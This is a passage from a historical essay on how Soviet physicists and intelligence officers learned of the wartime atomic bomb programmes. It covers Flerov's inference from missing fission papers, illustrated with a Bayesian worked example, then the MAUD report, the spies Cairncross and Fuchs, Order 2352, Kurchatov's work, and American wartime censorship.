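The absence of fission papers was the easiest evidence to check. Many laboratories had worked on fission, so the silence could not be due to one physicist falling ill or one experiment failing. The strength of this evidence depends on how many issues Flerov read. In early 1941, the *Physical Review* printed nearly three fission papers a month, or about 1.4 in each fortnightly issue. If papers had kept arriving at that rate, independently of one another, about one issue in four would have had none by chance. Four such issues in a row, covering two months,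 would have occurred by chance only about three times in a thousand, so a gap that long would have needed explaining.

Flerov did not say which issues he had seen. Judging by Stephens's bibliography, fission papers in the *Physical Review* became scarcer only in the second half of 1941 and ceased in 1942. If the newest issues in Voronezh dated from before the German invasion, Flerov should have found fission papers in them. Perhaps some later issues had reached the library despite the war. Otherwise, he misremembered a shortage of papers, or a lack of the ones he most wanted, as a complete absence.

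Szilard's attempt at secrecy in 1939 failed, so accounts that date the American silence from that year are wrong. Dyakov writes that open publications on uranium disappeared in the middle of 1940. Systematic withholding did begin then, but the number of publications fell later. Some accounts also list Germany among the silent countries, although its journals were still printing fission papers and Flerov named only Britain, France and the United States.

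A lack of fission papers might only have meant that physicists had lost interest in the subject, so it mattered whether the leading names had disappeared from the journals as well. Scientists who drop one open subject for another keep publishing, as Enrico Fermi would have if he had moved to cosmic rays. If he published nothing at all, he was probably doing work he could not publish, though not necessarily on uranium. The American radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited many nuclear physicists, and their names vanished from the journals too.

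The evidence for this observation is also weaker, because a reader had to check many issues to be sure that a particular author was missing. Fermi and Emilio Segrè published a short paper on splitting uranium with alpha particles in the *Physical Review* in the spring of 1941. A reader whose newest issue was from that summer would have had to conclude that Fermi was still publishing on fission.

The lack of response to the discovery of spontaneous fission struck Flerov personally, but it was the weakest evidence of the three. Most short papers attract no reply, and few laboratories had equipment sensitive enough to repeat the measurement, as Willard Libby's failed attempt had shown. A foreign laboratory would also have needed time to read the work, build an apparatus, collect a useful number of rare events and publish. The *Physical Review* had printed the first notice in July 1940, and a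 fuller report by Petrzhak and Flerov appeared in a Soviet journal only in April 1941. Flerov might well have found nothing by early 1942 even if no country had been keeping its research secret.

On the other hand, the discovery was surprising and important enough that some follow-up was likely. JF Ptak Science Books cites the American physicist Herbert York's account that Igor Golovin, later Kurchatov's biographer, treated the lack of an American response as a sign of a bomb effort. Flerov also would probably not have searched the journals so carefully if he had not wanted to see his own work in them.

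Papers on other branches of physics could have served as a control. War work reduces the output of physics as a whole, so it would be enough to explain a similar fall in papers on fission, magnetism and optics. But if only the fission papers disappeared, something specific must have happened to fission. Other nuclear physics, such as reactions in light elements, would be a better control, because the same people did that work with the same machines. This would allow for the possibility that radar had drawn away nuclear physicists in particular. Flerov had the journals in front of him and could have made such a comparison, but his recollections mention only the missing papers.

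### Weighing the silence

Flerov was making an argument from silence, an inference from the absence of something that one would otherwise expect to see. Its strength depends on how much more probable the absence is under one explanation than under another. This number is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule uses it to turn the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) into the odds after it (the posterior odds):

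posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, this becomes:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The numbers in this example are assumed, not estimated from data, and Flerov made no such calculation. Suppose a reader in early 1942 considers three explanations for the missing American papers: the United States has a weapon programme, its physicists are withholding results as a precaution without one, or they have abandoned uranium for other war tasks. The reader gives these explanations prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and judges the probability of the silence under each to be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The posterior probability of each explanation is its prior multiplied by the probability of the silence under it, divided by the sum of the three products.

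| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the silence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon programme | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Precautionary secrecy, no programme | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Work abandoned for other war tasks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The reader began by thinking American physicists were as likely to be hiding uranium results as to have none. After the silence, the odds are about four to one that they are hiding results. But the silence is almost as probable under precautionary secrecy as under a weapon programme (the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1), so it is much less useful for distinguishing a bomb programme from caution than for distinguishing secrecy from inactivity. The probability of a programme has risen from 0.2 to 0.35, almost entirely because inactivity has become less probable. To raise it to 0.9,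 the reader would need further evidence about 17 times as probable under a programme as under the alternatives combined.

The result is sensitive to the 0.2 probability of silence if physicists had moved to other war tasks. That figure assumes that some fission papers would still have come out, from people who stayed behind or had results waiting. By 1942 it looks too low, because so many American physicists had gone into war research that they would have published very little on fission anyway. If the figure is 0.6 instead, the posterior probabilities become 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, and the silence hardly changes the reader's mind about a weapon programme. The control would have helped here, because if other nuclear physics papers were still appearing, it would be hard to attribute the silence on fission to the general effect of the war, and a low figure would be reasonable again.

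The missing names could help distinguish a weapon programme from precautionary secrecy, which the missing papers leave unresolved. A physicist who withholds a few dangerous results can still publish harmless ones, as Fermi did in 1941, whereas one who works full-time on a bomb or on radar publishes almost nothing. Suppose, again for illustration, that the leading names would disappear with probability 0.9 under a weapon programme, 0.4 under precautionary secrecy and 0.9 under other war tasks. Starting from the posteriors in the table, the probabilities of the three explanations become about 0.47, 0.28 and 0.26. A weapon programme is now the most likely explanation, but radar and similar work have also become more likely. This calculation assumes that, under any one explanation, missing papers do not make missing names more likely. In practice they do, since a physicist who stops publishing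 on fission has fewer papers to put his name on, so the missing names would shift the probabilities less than calculated here.

The priors matter just as much, and those of Flerov and the Soviet officials were very different. Flerov had worked out a design and thought a bomb was feasible, so he could easily believe the Americans had reached the same conclusion. The officials had heard from their own experts that it was impractical. Suppose one of them gave an American programme a prior of 0.02 and moved the rest of the probability to other war tasks. With the original figures for the silence, his probability would rise to about 0.05. The same silence could therefore leave Flerov fairly confident and an official almost unmoved, with neither of them reasoning badly. Flerov's calculations may have been as important as the missing papers because they could change the official's prior.

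By early 1942, all three hypotheses were also partly true. The United States had decided to expand its uranium work, physicists were still withholding papers as they had before there was much of a programme, and most of their colleagues had gone to other war research. An outsider who settled on any one explanation would have missed part of the truth.

### How far Flerov was right

Flerov's conclusion was correct when he wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The American government had decided to enlarge the uranium project only about four months earlier, in December 1941. The time between the start of a hidden activity and an outsider's recognition of it is called the detection lag.

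Flerov's inference looks better than it was. The silence had begun as a precaution about eighteen months before the decision to start a programme, so the decision did not cause it. Flerov's method could show that the Americans were hiding something, but not when they had moved from precaution to a programme.

Flerov's inference was right about the United States, but he had expected the bomb to come from Germany. He could learn very little about German work from American journals. German papers would have been more relevant, but they were still appearing and would have misled him. A reader who relied on silence alone would have noticed the American effort and missed the German one, which Flerov thought the most dangerous.

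The Soviet Union itself shows how the inference could fail. Soviet fission papers also stopped in 1941. That spring, a Soviet journal had published the report on spontaneous fission. The same year, the journal *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk* published the first part of a new survey by Zeldovich and Khariton. They had submitted the second part, which contained a correct estimate of the critical mass, but according to Dyakov it did not appear until 1983. An American following Soviet physics would have seen an active field go quiet, its leading researchers disappear from the journals, and the second part of an important survey fail to appear.

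Flerov's reasoning would have led that American to suspect a secret Soviet bomb programme, but there was none. Soviet fission papers had stopped because the work had stopped. Kurchatov was protecting ships from mines, and Flerov was servicing aircraft. To someone abroad who looked only at fission research, Soviet inactivity in early 1942 would have looked much as American secrecy did to Flerov in Voronezh. Comparing fission papers with those in other branches of physics might have prevented the mistake, because the evacuation of the institutes disrupted every branch.

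## Stolen documents and the Soviet decision of September 1942

When Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, Soviet intelligence had held the main British report on the uranium bomb for about six months. In it, British physicists stated that a bomb was feasible and described how to make one, which answered questions that the missing papers had left open. Spies had obtained the report in about three months, but officials took much longer to believe it. The Soviet government did not restart uranium research until September 1942, and it gave the work high priority only in August 1945.

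### The MAUD report

The report grew out of a calculation that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made at the University of Birmingham in early 1940. They found that a bomb made with highly enriched uranium would need only kilograms of it. For natural uranium, Francis Perrin had calculated a critical mass of about 40 tonnes, according to doc.surf's *maud committee*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. The British government asked six physicists, who became known as the MAUD Committee, to check Frisch and Peierls's result.

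The committee reported in July 1941. According to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), it found that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that producing it would take two to three years. The committee expected an explosion equal to about 1,800 tons of TNT and estimated that a plant to separate the uranium would cost about £5 million. Based on the report, Churchill decided that Britain should go ahead.

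The committee also recommended a method of separation, called gaseous diffusion. Uranium and fluorine form a compound, uranium hexafluoride, that turns into a gas when gently heated. Lighter molecules of a gas move slightly faster than heavier ones, so they pass more often through the tiny holes of a membrane. A hexafluoride molecule has a mass of 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. Average speed is inversely proportional to the square root of mass, so the ratio of the speeds is:

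√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

One membrane can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 per cent. Gudin (2025), in *Свердловск и становление атомного проекта СССР* (Sverdlovsk and the making of the Soviet atomic project), gives the same limit. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 requires raising that ratio from about 0.007 to 9, a factor of roughly 1,250. If n is the number of stages, 1.0043ⁿ must be about 1,250, so the gas has to pass through almost 1,700 membranes in succession, even if each works perfectly.

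The report gave the amount of material, the method, the cost and the date, and it implied that a country building a bomb would need a very large factory. A reader could not have learned any of this from the fact that papers were missing.

The critical mass was the least surprising part of the documents. Holloway says that Zeldovich and Khariton's unpublished work of 1941 had already put it at 10 kilograms. They had started from a paper on critical mass that Peierls had published after wondering whether he should. They could not have worked out for themselves that physicists advising the British government had reached almost the same figure and wanted to build the bomb.

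### Cairncross and Fuchs

The report reached Moscow in October 1941. Holloway names the spy as John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who oversaw secret scientific committees. Cairncross passed the report to Anatoly Gorsky at the Soviet embassy in London. Gorsky was the local head of intelligence for the NKVD, the secret police under Lavrenty Beria. Historians usually also credit Cairncross with an earlier report on the British bomb discussions, which Gorsky sent in late September.

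Cairncross later denied having passed on atomic secrets. *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* (Vassiliev, 2007), a set of notes Vassiliev took in the KGB's archives in the 1990s, contains evidence against his denial. In late 1941 Moscow told the London station to check a rumour about uranium-235 through "Liszt", the code name for Cairncross. A year later it asked what "Liszt" could still get on uranium from his previous place of work. These messages show that Moscow regarded him as a source on uranium, but they don't prove that he supplied the MAUD report.

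Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), a separate service, had its own source, Klaus Fuchs, a German communist and refugee physicist who had joined Peierls in Birmingham in 1941. According to an NKVD message of January 1944, in the Russian text of Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook #1* (2008), he was recruited in August 1941 on the recommendation of a leading German communist. He worked from conviction and drew no regular pay, although he did not refuse a gift of money. Soviet cables that American codebreakers later deciphered fit that date. CIA's *Venona Part II Selected Messages 1939 1957* lists a cable of 10 August 1941 from the GRU in London about an interview with Fuchs, and The Black Vault's *The VENONA Documents, August 1941* indexes a message from the same month under his name and a "probable Atomic Energy Project".

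It is harder to establish what Fuchs handed over in those first months. According to a GRU report of January 1944, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, he had supplied theoretical calculations on fission and on making a uranium bomb, which the GRU valued highly. The claim is believable because he was working on the theory of the bomb with the man who had begun it. He passed on his famous information about the plutonium bomb later, from Los Alamos in New Mexico, so it did not affect the 1942 decision.

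Fuchs and Cairncross worked in different places and reported to different services, so a British deception would have had to use both channels. Together, their papers should have made the British project easier to believe in, but only if someone compared them, and the services kept their agents apart. The NKVD message describing Fuchs's history dates from his transfer from the GRU to the NKVD, more than two years after he began spying.

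### Rumours from New York and bulletins from Cambridge

Other information reached Moscow by word of mouth, and much of it was wrong. On 24 November 1941 an officer in New York cabled that the American chemist Harold Urey and two colleagues were in London, developing an explosive of enormous power. They were supposedly adjusting its strength so that the aircraft dropping it could get more than 200 miles away. The officer had heard this from a doctor, who had heard it from a friend said to be Urey's chief assistant. Moscow guessed that the substance was uranium-235 and asked London to investigate. In December Gorsky confirmed that Urey and Pegram had visited in November in connection with uranium-235, but "Liszt" could not find out what they had come to do.

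A second report came from a conversation in March 1942. Clarence Hiskey, a chemistry instructor at Columbia, was walking an old friend to the New York subway when he began to talk about a bomb that could destroy the whole city. The friend laughed, and Hiskey got angry and said more than he had meant to. He said that the bomb might melt buildings across perhaps hundreds of miles, that the Germans were far ahead, and that his laboratory was planning a test in a desert. He then swore the friend to silence, but the friend reported the conversation to Soviet intelligence. Nobody at Columbia could have been ready to test a bomb, since Fermi's group was still more than eight months from its first chain reaction. Hiskey was right that a large group was working in great haste, and he probably believed what he said about Germany, since many American physicists feared a German bomb.

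Officers in Moscow replied on 5 April 1942. They accepted that the Americans were doing major work on uranium-235, but thought the report exaggerated what they had achieved. Having the British documents helped them judge this better than they could have from the conversation alone. Their seven questions to New York show how much they still did not know. They asked how the Americans separated uranium-235, what stage research on a bomb had reached, who was designing its casing, how it would be detonated, how workers were to protect themselves from radioactivity, what the Germans were doing, and whether anyone had moved the work from the laboratory to the factory.

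The best source on progress in 1943 was Engelbert Broda, an Austrian communist in England. Since January 1942 he had been an assistant to Hans Halban, the physicist who received the American appeal for secrecy in 1939 and now worked in Cambridge. Broda wrote a detailed report on his own initiative. Gorsky told Moscow about it in December 1942, and Broda met a Soviet officer in a London Underground station on 24 January 1943. The British laboratory received American progress bulletins, so Broda could describe the work of both countries. He said the Americans were well ahead in his field. According to Vassiliev, the NKVD still called him its main source on the bomb in both countries in August 1943. His reports came too late to influence the order of September 1942, but they reached Moscow while its leaders were deciding what to do next.

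### Why nobody acted on the report in 1941

In October 1941 the German army was advancing on Moscow, and the British expected to need two or three years to make a bomb. Even a Soviet official who fully believed the MAUD report could therefore have put it aside. Holloway gives this as one of two reasons for the delay, and it would have been enough by itself.

The other reason was that Beria did not trust the report. The Cambridge spies, a group of British agents that included Cairncross, were sending such good material that Beria suspected a trap. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria feared a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into costly research that would lead nowhere. Even after the government had ordered research to resume, Beria told the scientists that they would all go "into the cellars" if the material proved to be a deception.

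Beria had some reason to be suspicious, since a false document is easy to make and he could not rely on the spies' word that this one was genuine. But a physicist can check a technical report without trusting the person who delivered it. Soviet physicists could have repeated the calculation of the critical mass, and Zeldovich and Khariton had already done a similar one. By comparing their figure with the British one, Beria could have ruled out the crudest kind of deception, a bomb that was impossible in principle. The British might also have tried a subtler deception, such as describing a separation method that they knew would fail in practice, and Soviet physicists would have needed experiments as well as calculations to detect it.

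No physicist is known to have made even the simple check before the order of September 1942. Holloway says Kurchatov first saw the stolen papers, including the Russian translation of the MAUD report, that October or November. The secrecy that protected the agents had for a year kept the documents from the people best able to judge them.

Opinion within the NKVD also varied more than Beria's doubts suggest. The officers who wrote to New York in April 1942 took it for granted that Britain, Germany and the United States were all working intensively on uranium. Beria was slower to commit himself on paper. Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, prepared a detailed analysis of the stolen material. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) write in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* that Beria used this analysis in autumn 1942 to compile a memorandum for Stalin. The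 memorandum covered military work on atomic energy abroad and the case for starting such work in the Soviet Union. The catalogue of Russia's Presidential Library, prlib.ru, dates it to 6 October 1942, a year after the MAUD report arrived and eight days after the government ordered research to resume.

### Order 2352

Stalin signed the order on 28 September 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad. Its text is in Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), a title that wrongly makes the Soviet committee Ukrainian. The State Defence Committee instructed the Academy of Sciences, and Abram Ioffe by name, to resume research on whether atomic energy could be obtained by splitting uranium. It wanted a report by 1 April 1943 on the possibility of a uranium bomb or uranium fuel. The work was divided as follows:

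| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, under Fritz Lange | Design a laboratory centrifuge to separate uranium-235 | 20 October 1942 |
| A machinery plant in Kazan | Build Lange's centrifuge | 1 January 1943 |
| Institute of Radiology | Build apparatus for separation by thermal diffusion | 1 January 1943 |
| Institute of Radiology and Physico-Technical Institute | Separate enough uranium-235 for experiments | 1 March 1943 |
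| A new laboratory of the atomic nucleus | Investigate whether uranium-235 nuclei can be split | 1 April 1943 |

Thermal diffusion separates isotopes with a temperature difference, because lighter molecules tend to drift towards the hot side. A centrifuge spins a gas so that heavier molecules collect towards the wall. Lange, Maslov and Shpinel had proposed a centrifuge in 1940.

In the order, the committee asked the scientists to find out whether a nuclear bomb was possible. It did not tell anyone to build one, though the Wilson Center Digital Archive describes the order as the official start of a project to produce a bomb. Two months later, on 28 November 1942, the NKVD still understood the main decision to be ahead, as Moscow urged Gorsky to find more material on uranium because the leadership intended to take "a decision of national importance".

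### What caused the order

Participants and later writers have credited the order to Flerov's letter, to the spies and to Kaftanov, the official responsible for science. The documents of 1942 are a better guide than any of these claims, because many of those who told the story had a stake in it. Kaftanov was describing his own role. The Russian foreign intelligence service released its files on atomic espionage in 1992, after the failed coup of August 1991 had discredited the KGB. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) suggests that the service wanted to restore its reputation. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, write that the leaders heeded scientists whose case was supported by intelligence. They also date the Manhattan Project to the summer of 1940, two years too early, so their account of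 events abroad needs to be treated with care.

Beria's memorandum came after the order, so it cannot have prompted it. He may have spoken to Stalin earlier, but the order shows little sign of his involvement. He is not among the listed recipients of its full text, which went to Vyacheslav Molotov, who was Stalin's deputy on the committee, to Kaftanov and Ioffe, and to the president of the Academy and the government's chief administrator.

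The technical plan is more revealing because it omits diffusion through membranes, the method the MAUD Committee had recommended. The State Defense Committee instead assigned work on the centrifuge and thermal diffusion, both of which Lange's group had proposed before the war. It also asked scientists to investigate whether uranium-235 could be split, although Nier had confirmed that in 1940 and the British had designed a bomb around it. According to Holloway, Ioffe drafted the order, and he seems to have worked from what Soviet physicists already knew. If he had had the MAUD report, he would probably have written a different plan.

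Espionage may still have influenced the decision. The people who asked Ioffe for a draft could have known about the British project without telling him, just as Kurchatov later hid the origin of his information from his own staff. So although the order's contents are good evidence of what its drafter knew, they are weak evidence of why Stalin signed it.

Information about Germany may have mattered too. Kaftanov recalled that in 1942 he received, through the sabotage specialist Ilya Starinov, a notebook taken from a dead German officer on the coast of the Sea of Azov. It contained notes on uranium and the materials needed to release its energy. Kaftanov consulted the physicist Alexander Leipunsky, who thought that practical results were many years off and advised against starting such work during the war. Holloway says that information about German work on a bomb reached Stalin just before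 Ioffe's draft, by a different route from the British documents. He may mean the notebook. It could show only that someone in the German army was interested in uranium, but even weak evidence of a German bomb was more alarming than strong evidence of a British one, because Germany was the enemy.

Kaftanov also recalled that he and Ioffe had recommended a nuclear research centre, and that Stalin agreed after they discussed the cost. The distribution list shows that both men were central to the matter, but Kaftanov's account of what Stalin said rests on his memory alone.

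There is no known record that Stalin read Flerov's letter, although one of Flerov's letters reached Kaftanov. On 5 June 1942, almost four months before the September order, officials decided to recall Flerov and other physicists, which shows that they were already preparing to revive the work. This fits the view that Flerov's campaign helped, through Kaftanov and Ioffe, whether or not Stalin saw the letter. But the recall came after both the letters and the intelligence reports of that spring, so its date alone cannot show how much each contributed.

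Most likely, Kaftanov and Ioffe brought the proposal after Flerov had helped persuade them, and reports of foreign work made the leadership willing to listen. Maslov's appeal of February 1941, made before the Soviet Union was at war and without intelligence to support it, had failed. The missing evidence is a record of what Stalin and Molotov had heard before 28 September.

### Kurchatov reads the stolen papers

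Molotov, who oversaw the project for the government, needed someone to lead it. He recalled asking Pyotr Kapitsa, who told him that the atomic bomb was a weapon for the future and not for this war. Kurchatov made a good impression on Molotov, who described him as the youngest candidate and still unknown. Holloway says Kurchatov doubted that the project could yield anything in time and was reluctant to leave the war work he was doing for the navy.

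The documents changed Kurchatov's view of the problem. In Holloway's paraphrase, he concluded that the bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that very good physicists had written the report. On 27 November 1942 he sent Molotov an analysis of the intelligence and proposed a large expansion of Soviet work, under a special committee chaired by Molotov. The next day the NKVD asked its London station for more material before a decision of national importance. On 11 February 1943 the State Defence Committee made Kurchatov scientific head of the uranium work and set a new deadline of 5 July for the report on feasibility.

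Kurchatov wrote his fullest surviving assessment of separation methods on 7 March 1943. Gudin quotes him as saying that isotope separation was the most valuable part of the material. British physicists regarded diffusion through a membrane as the only practical method. This surprised Soviet physicists, who had thought the centrifuge far superior and diffusion almost useless for heavy elements, so their original plan had covered only Lange's centrifuge. One document gave them a strong reason to pursue diffusion.

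In a second note that month, on 22 March, Kurchatov followed up some brief remarks in the stolen papers about using uranium-238 as well. He went back to the last American papers on elements heavier than uranium, including the neptunium letter of June 1940 that Breit's committee had been too late to stop. He then worked out that a reactor could produce element 94, plutonium, for a bomb. He needed both the stolen documents and the open literature to see this, because each was incomplete on the point.

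Kurchatov shared some of Beria's suspicion and asked whether the papers reflected actual research abroad or were invented to mislead Soviet science. Unlike Beria, he could test them. Isaak Kikoin, a physicist in Sverdlovsk who became Kurchatov's deputy, examined material on diffusion and reported in July 1944 that his group's own work on the question had led to similar conclusions. Such agreement between the papers and the group's own results is strong evidence against deception.

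The change of direction was slow. Kikoin and Zeldovich took up diffusion, and Lev Artsimovich tried to separate the isotopes with electric and magnetic fields, but Lange kept working on the centrifuge. His machine weighed about a ton. When it arrived in Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1943, nobody had assembled it before, and Kikoin complained that Lange had done no experiments on a model. In September Kikoin reported that diffusion experiments had stopped while he was away because the man responsible for them was busy with the centrifuge. In the spring of 1944 the centrifuge was still giving random results.

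In 1945, Kikoin's group gave up on using the centrifuge industrially. They expected it to yield about 0.01 grams a day for each metre of its length. At that rate, a one-metre machine would have taken about 3,000 years to make the 11 kilograms in the MAUD report. The British advice was sound for the machinery of the 1940s.

Few people at the laboratory knew where the advice came from. According to one account that Gudin cites, Kurchatov asked permission to show the intelligence to his brother Boris and to Kikoin. He later shared some of it with Khariton. Many of his colleagues supposed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and they admired his scientific intuition. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that the stolen information shortened the project by about a year. Physicists still had to check each result, and the factories still had to be built.

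### A small project until Hiroshima

The Academy founded Laboratory No. 2, under Kurchatov, on 12 April 1943, eleven days after the report on a bomb was originally due. Kurchatov started with 20 kilograms of uranium, one gram of radium, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and 500 square metres of space. That July he told Molotov that the country needed to accumulate 100 tons of uranium in 1944 and 1945, 5,000 times what he had. He also asked for a diffusion machine with 20 stages, though a plant to make bomb material would need well over a thousand.

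His group had to begin with the simplest parts. It took until late 1943 for a chemist to prepare a 100-gram sample of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that diffusion requires. A mechanic named Ivan Polyakov made the first membranes by pricking holes in copper foil with a fine needle. In 1944 he built a machine to punch the holes, but they were still too large, so the group had to switch to pressed metal powder.

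By 1944 the laboratory had about 100 people, including support staff, and a budget of 4 million roubles. That September, after spending a month studying 3,000 pages of new intelligence, Kurchatov wrote to Beria. *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1944) describes a concentration of scientific and technical effort abroad on a scale never seen before, and calls the situation at home "completely unsatisfactory". Although the Soviet Union now had excellent information about the American project, and Kurchatov, as scientific head of the Soviet one, believed it, he was still pleading for resources.

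On 3 December 1944 the State Defence Committee put Beria in charge of the uranium work, which then moved faster but remained small. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, roughly as many as the German project. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for 400 more people for the laboratory. The project was still desperately short of uranium, but that month Khariton and Kikoin went to Germany and found at least 100 tons of uranium oxide. Kurchatov later said this had saved about a year in starting a reactor.

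Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July 1945, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons. Stalin probably received this report shortly before he met Truman at Potsdam, though Holloway says the evidence is not certain. Stalin knew that the bomb existed and had signed orders expanding his own project, but he did not make it urgent until after the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. On 20 August he set up a Special Committee to control all the uranium work and a new directorate to build the plants, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

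## Press leaks, censorship orders, uranium purchases and fogged film

Soviet agents inside the British and American work sent Moscow technical papers, but the Manhattan Project also left traces, most of which a foreign observer could have noticed. It employed some 130,000 people, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, and it took over land, bought raw materials and used a great deal of electricity. There is little evidence that Moscow learned anything from these traces. The exception is the Soviet attempt to buy uranium in 1943, when Soviet officials saw for themselves how the Americans responded.

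### More than 1,500 leak investigations

The Army's official history of the project, declassified by the Department of Energy, records more than 1,500 investigations of "loose talk" or leakage from September 1943 onward, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been inadvertent. Security officers took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material, usually reprimanding the offender and mentioning the Espionage Act. The history separately lists about 100 cases of suspected espionage.

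The total is a poor measure of what foreign governments learned. It covers only talk that security officers heard about, and a careless remark to a neighbour could count as a case even if the neighbour never repeated it.

Some investigations found no leak. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about "the devastating energy contained in minute quantities of Uranium 235", which they contrasted with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless. A churchgoer would have taken the mention of uranium for popular science, but it alarmed the security officers because they knew that the Army was building a plant in Tennessee to separate uranium-235.

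### A request to 13,000 newspapers

During the war, the US Office of Censorship sent editors lists of subjects to avoid, but compliance was voluntary and it could not fine those who ignored them. On 28 June 1943 its director, Byron Price, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. According to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017), he asked them not to mention atomic energy, atomic fission or atom smashing, or the military use of radioactive materials, heavy water or cyclotrons. He also listed polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium and deuterium.

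Even someone with no earlier suspicions would have learned from the note that the government had a military interest in atomic energy. The list of elements was a less reliable guide to what the project used. Uranium was essential, and polonium went into the device that supplied a bomb's first neutrons, but ytterbium, hafnium and rhenium had no obvious use and were probably padding. The list omitted plutonium, whose discovery was still secret. Asking 13,000 editors not to mention it would have revealed that it existed.

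*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes this problem, in which officials have to reveal part of a secret when they ask people to keep it. The note did not stop the leaks, and project staff had counted 77 violations by September 1944. It is not known whether a copy reached Moscow, but it would have added little there by June 1943, because Igor Kurchatov had been reading the stolen British documents for more than six months.

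Price had written the note because of earlier press stories. Newspapers had begun to mention the construction at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and the government told the censors about the project only on 30 March 1943. A few days later the British Ministry of Information revealed that saboteurs had blown up a heavy-water plant at Rjukan in Norway. The *New York Times* explained on 4 April that heavy water might help to release the energy of the atom. Readers would have thought of a German weapon, but the raid was also evidence that the Allies considered heavy water important.

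The plainest published hint came earlier, on 14 August 1941, when the *New York Times* reported a complaint by John J. O'Neill, president of the National Association of Science Writers, that the government was censoring news of uranium-235. "No scientist dares discuss what he is doing," he said. Flerov later had to infer the secrecy from the absence of published papers. But O'Neill also claimed that a ten-pound bomb would blast a hole 25 miles across. Splitting every nucleus in ten pounds of uranium-235 would release energy equal to roughly 80,000 tons of TNT, which could destroy a city but could not make such a crater. A sceptical reader might therefore have dismissed the whole complaint. There is no sign that the report influenced anyone in Moscow, although a clipping from the same newspaper had helped to start the Soviet Uranium Commission a year earlier.

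### A bomb in a science-fiction magazine

Price's note did not mention fiction, and in March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an agent of the Seilla who has to destroy an atomic bomb built by the Sixa. The names are "Allies" and "Axis" spelled backwards. Benford (1995) says that the bomb in the story would not have worked, but that Cartmill correctly presented the separation of uranium-235 as the main problem.

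The magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, had supplied most of the science. In August 1943 he wrote to Cartmill that researchers had separated uranium-235 and held pounds of it, which he called "fact, not theory". He was wrong. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later testified that the project produced no material suitable for a bomb until at least 1944. Campbell knew the published physics well but was guessing how far anyone had got.

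Arthur Riley of the Army's Counter-Intelligence Corps visited Campbell on 8 March. According to Berger (1984), Campbell took full responsibility for the technical material and said it came from his own knowledge and imagination. Riley learned that Campbell had recently had lunch with an engineer from Bell Labs, which worked for the project, and with another writer whose daughter had supplied "atomic copper" to a naval laboratory, where the chemist and science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov received it. In California, another agent monitored Cartmill's post and had his letter carrier question him about the story. Cartmill at first said he had relied on general knowledge, but in May he showed an agent Campbell's letters.

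Campbell persuaded the officers that everything in the story came from material in public libraries, and SF Encyclopedia's *Cartmill, Cleve* notes that this was true. Lieutenant Colonel W. B. Parsons, a security officer at Oak Ridge, still objected to having the information in one convenient place. The authorities sent Campbell a stern letter, and the New York Review of Science Fiction found that atomic war stories disappeared from his magazine for the next year.

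For an ordinary reader, "Deadline" was almost worthless as evidence of an American bomb, because *Astounding* would probably have published it whether or not the project existed. In May 1941 the magazine had already published Robert Heinlein's story about a secret project to make a weapon from uranium-235. The Army's inquiry was much better evidence, because officers had little reason to question a magazine editor about uranium unless the Army was using it. Campbell could have inferred this from Riley's visit. Neither the story nor the inquiry is known to have reached Moscow.

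William Stephens, whose bibliography records the decline in fission papers, took the same approach further after the war. He and eight colleagues had worked on radar at the University of Pennsylvania, and in autumn 1945 they used pre-war papers and Smyth's official report to work out how the bomb functioned. According to Wellerstein, their draft book included implosion, the still secret method of squeezing uranium or plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, realised that if the Army asked them to remove anything less than the whole subject of how a bomb comes together, the request would show them which of their ideas was right. Groves had the whole section removed. The physicists had a large advantage over anyone trying this in 1944, because they knew that the bomb worked.

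### Secret towns and their electricity

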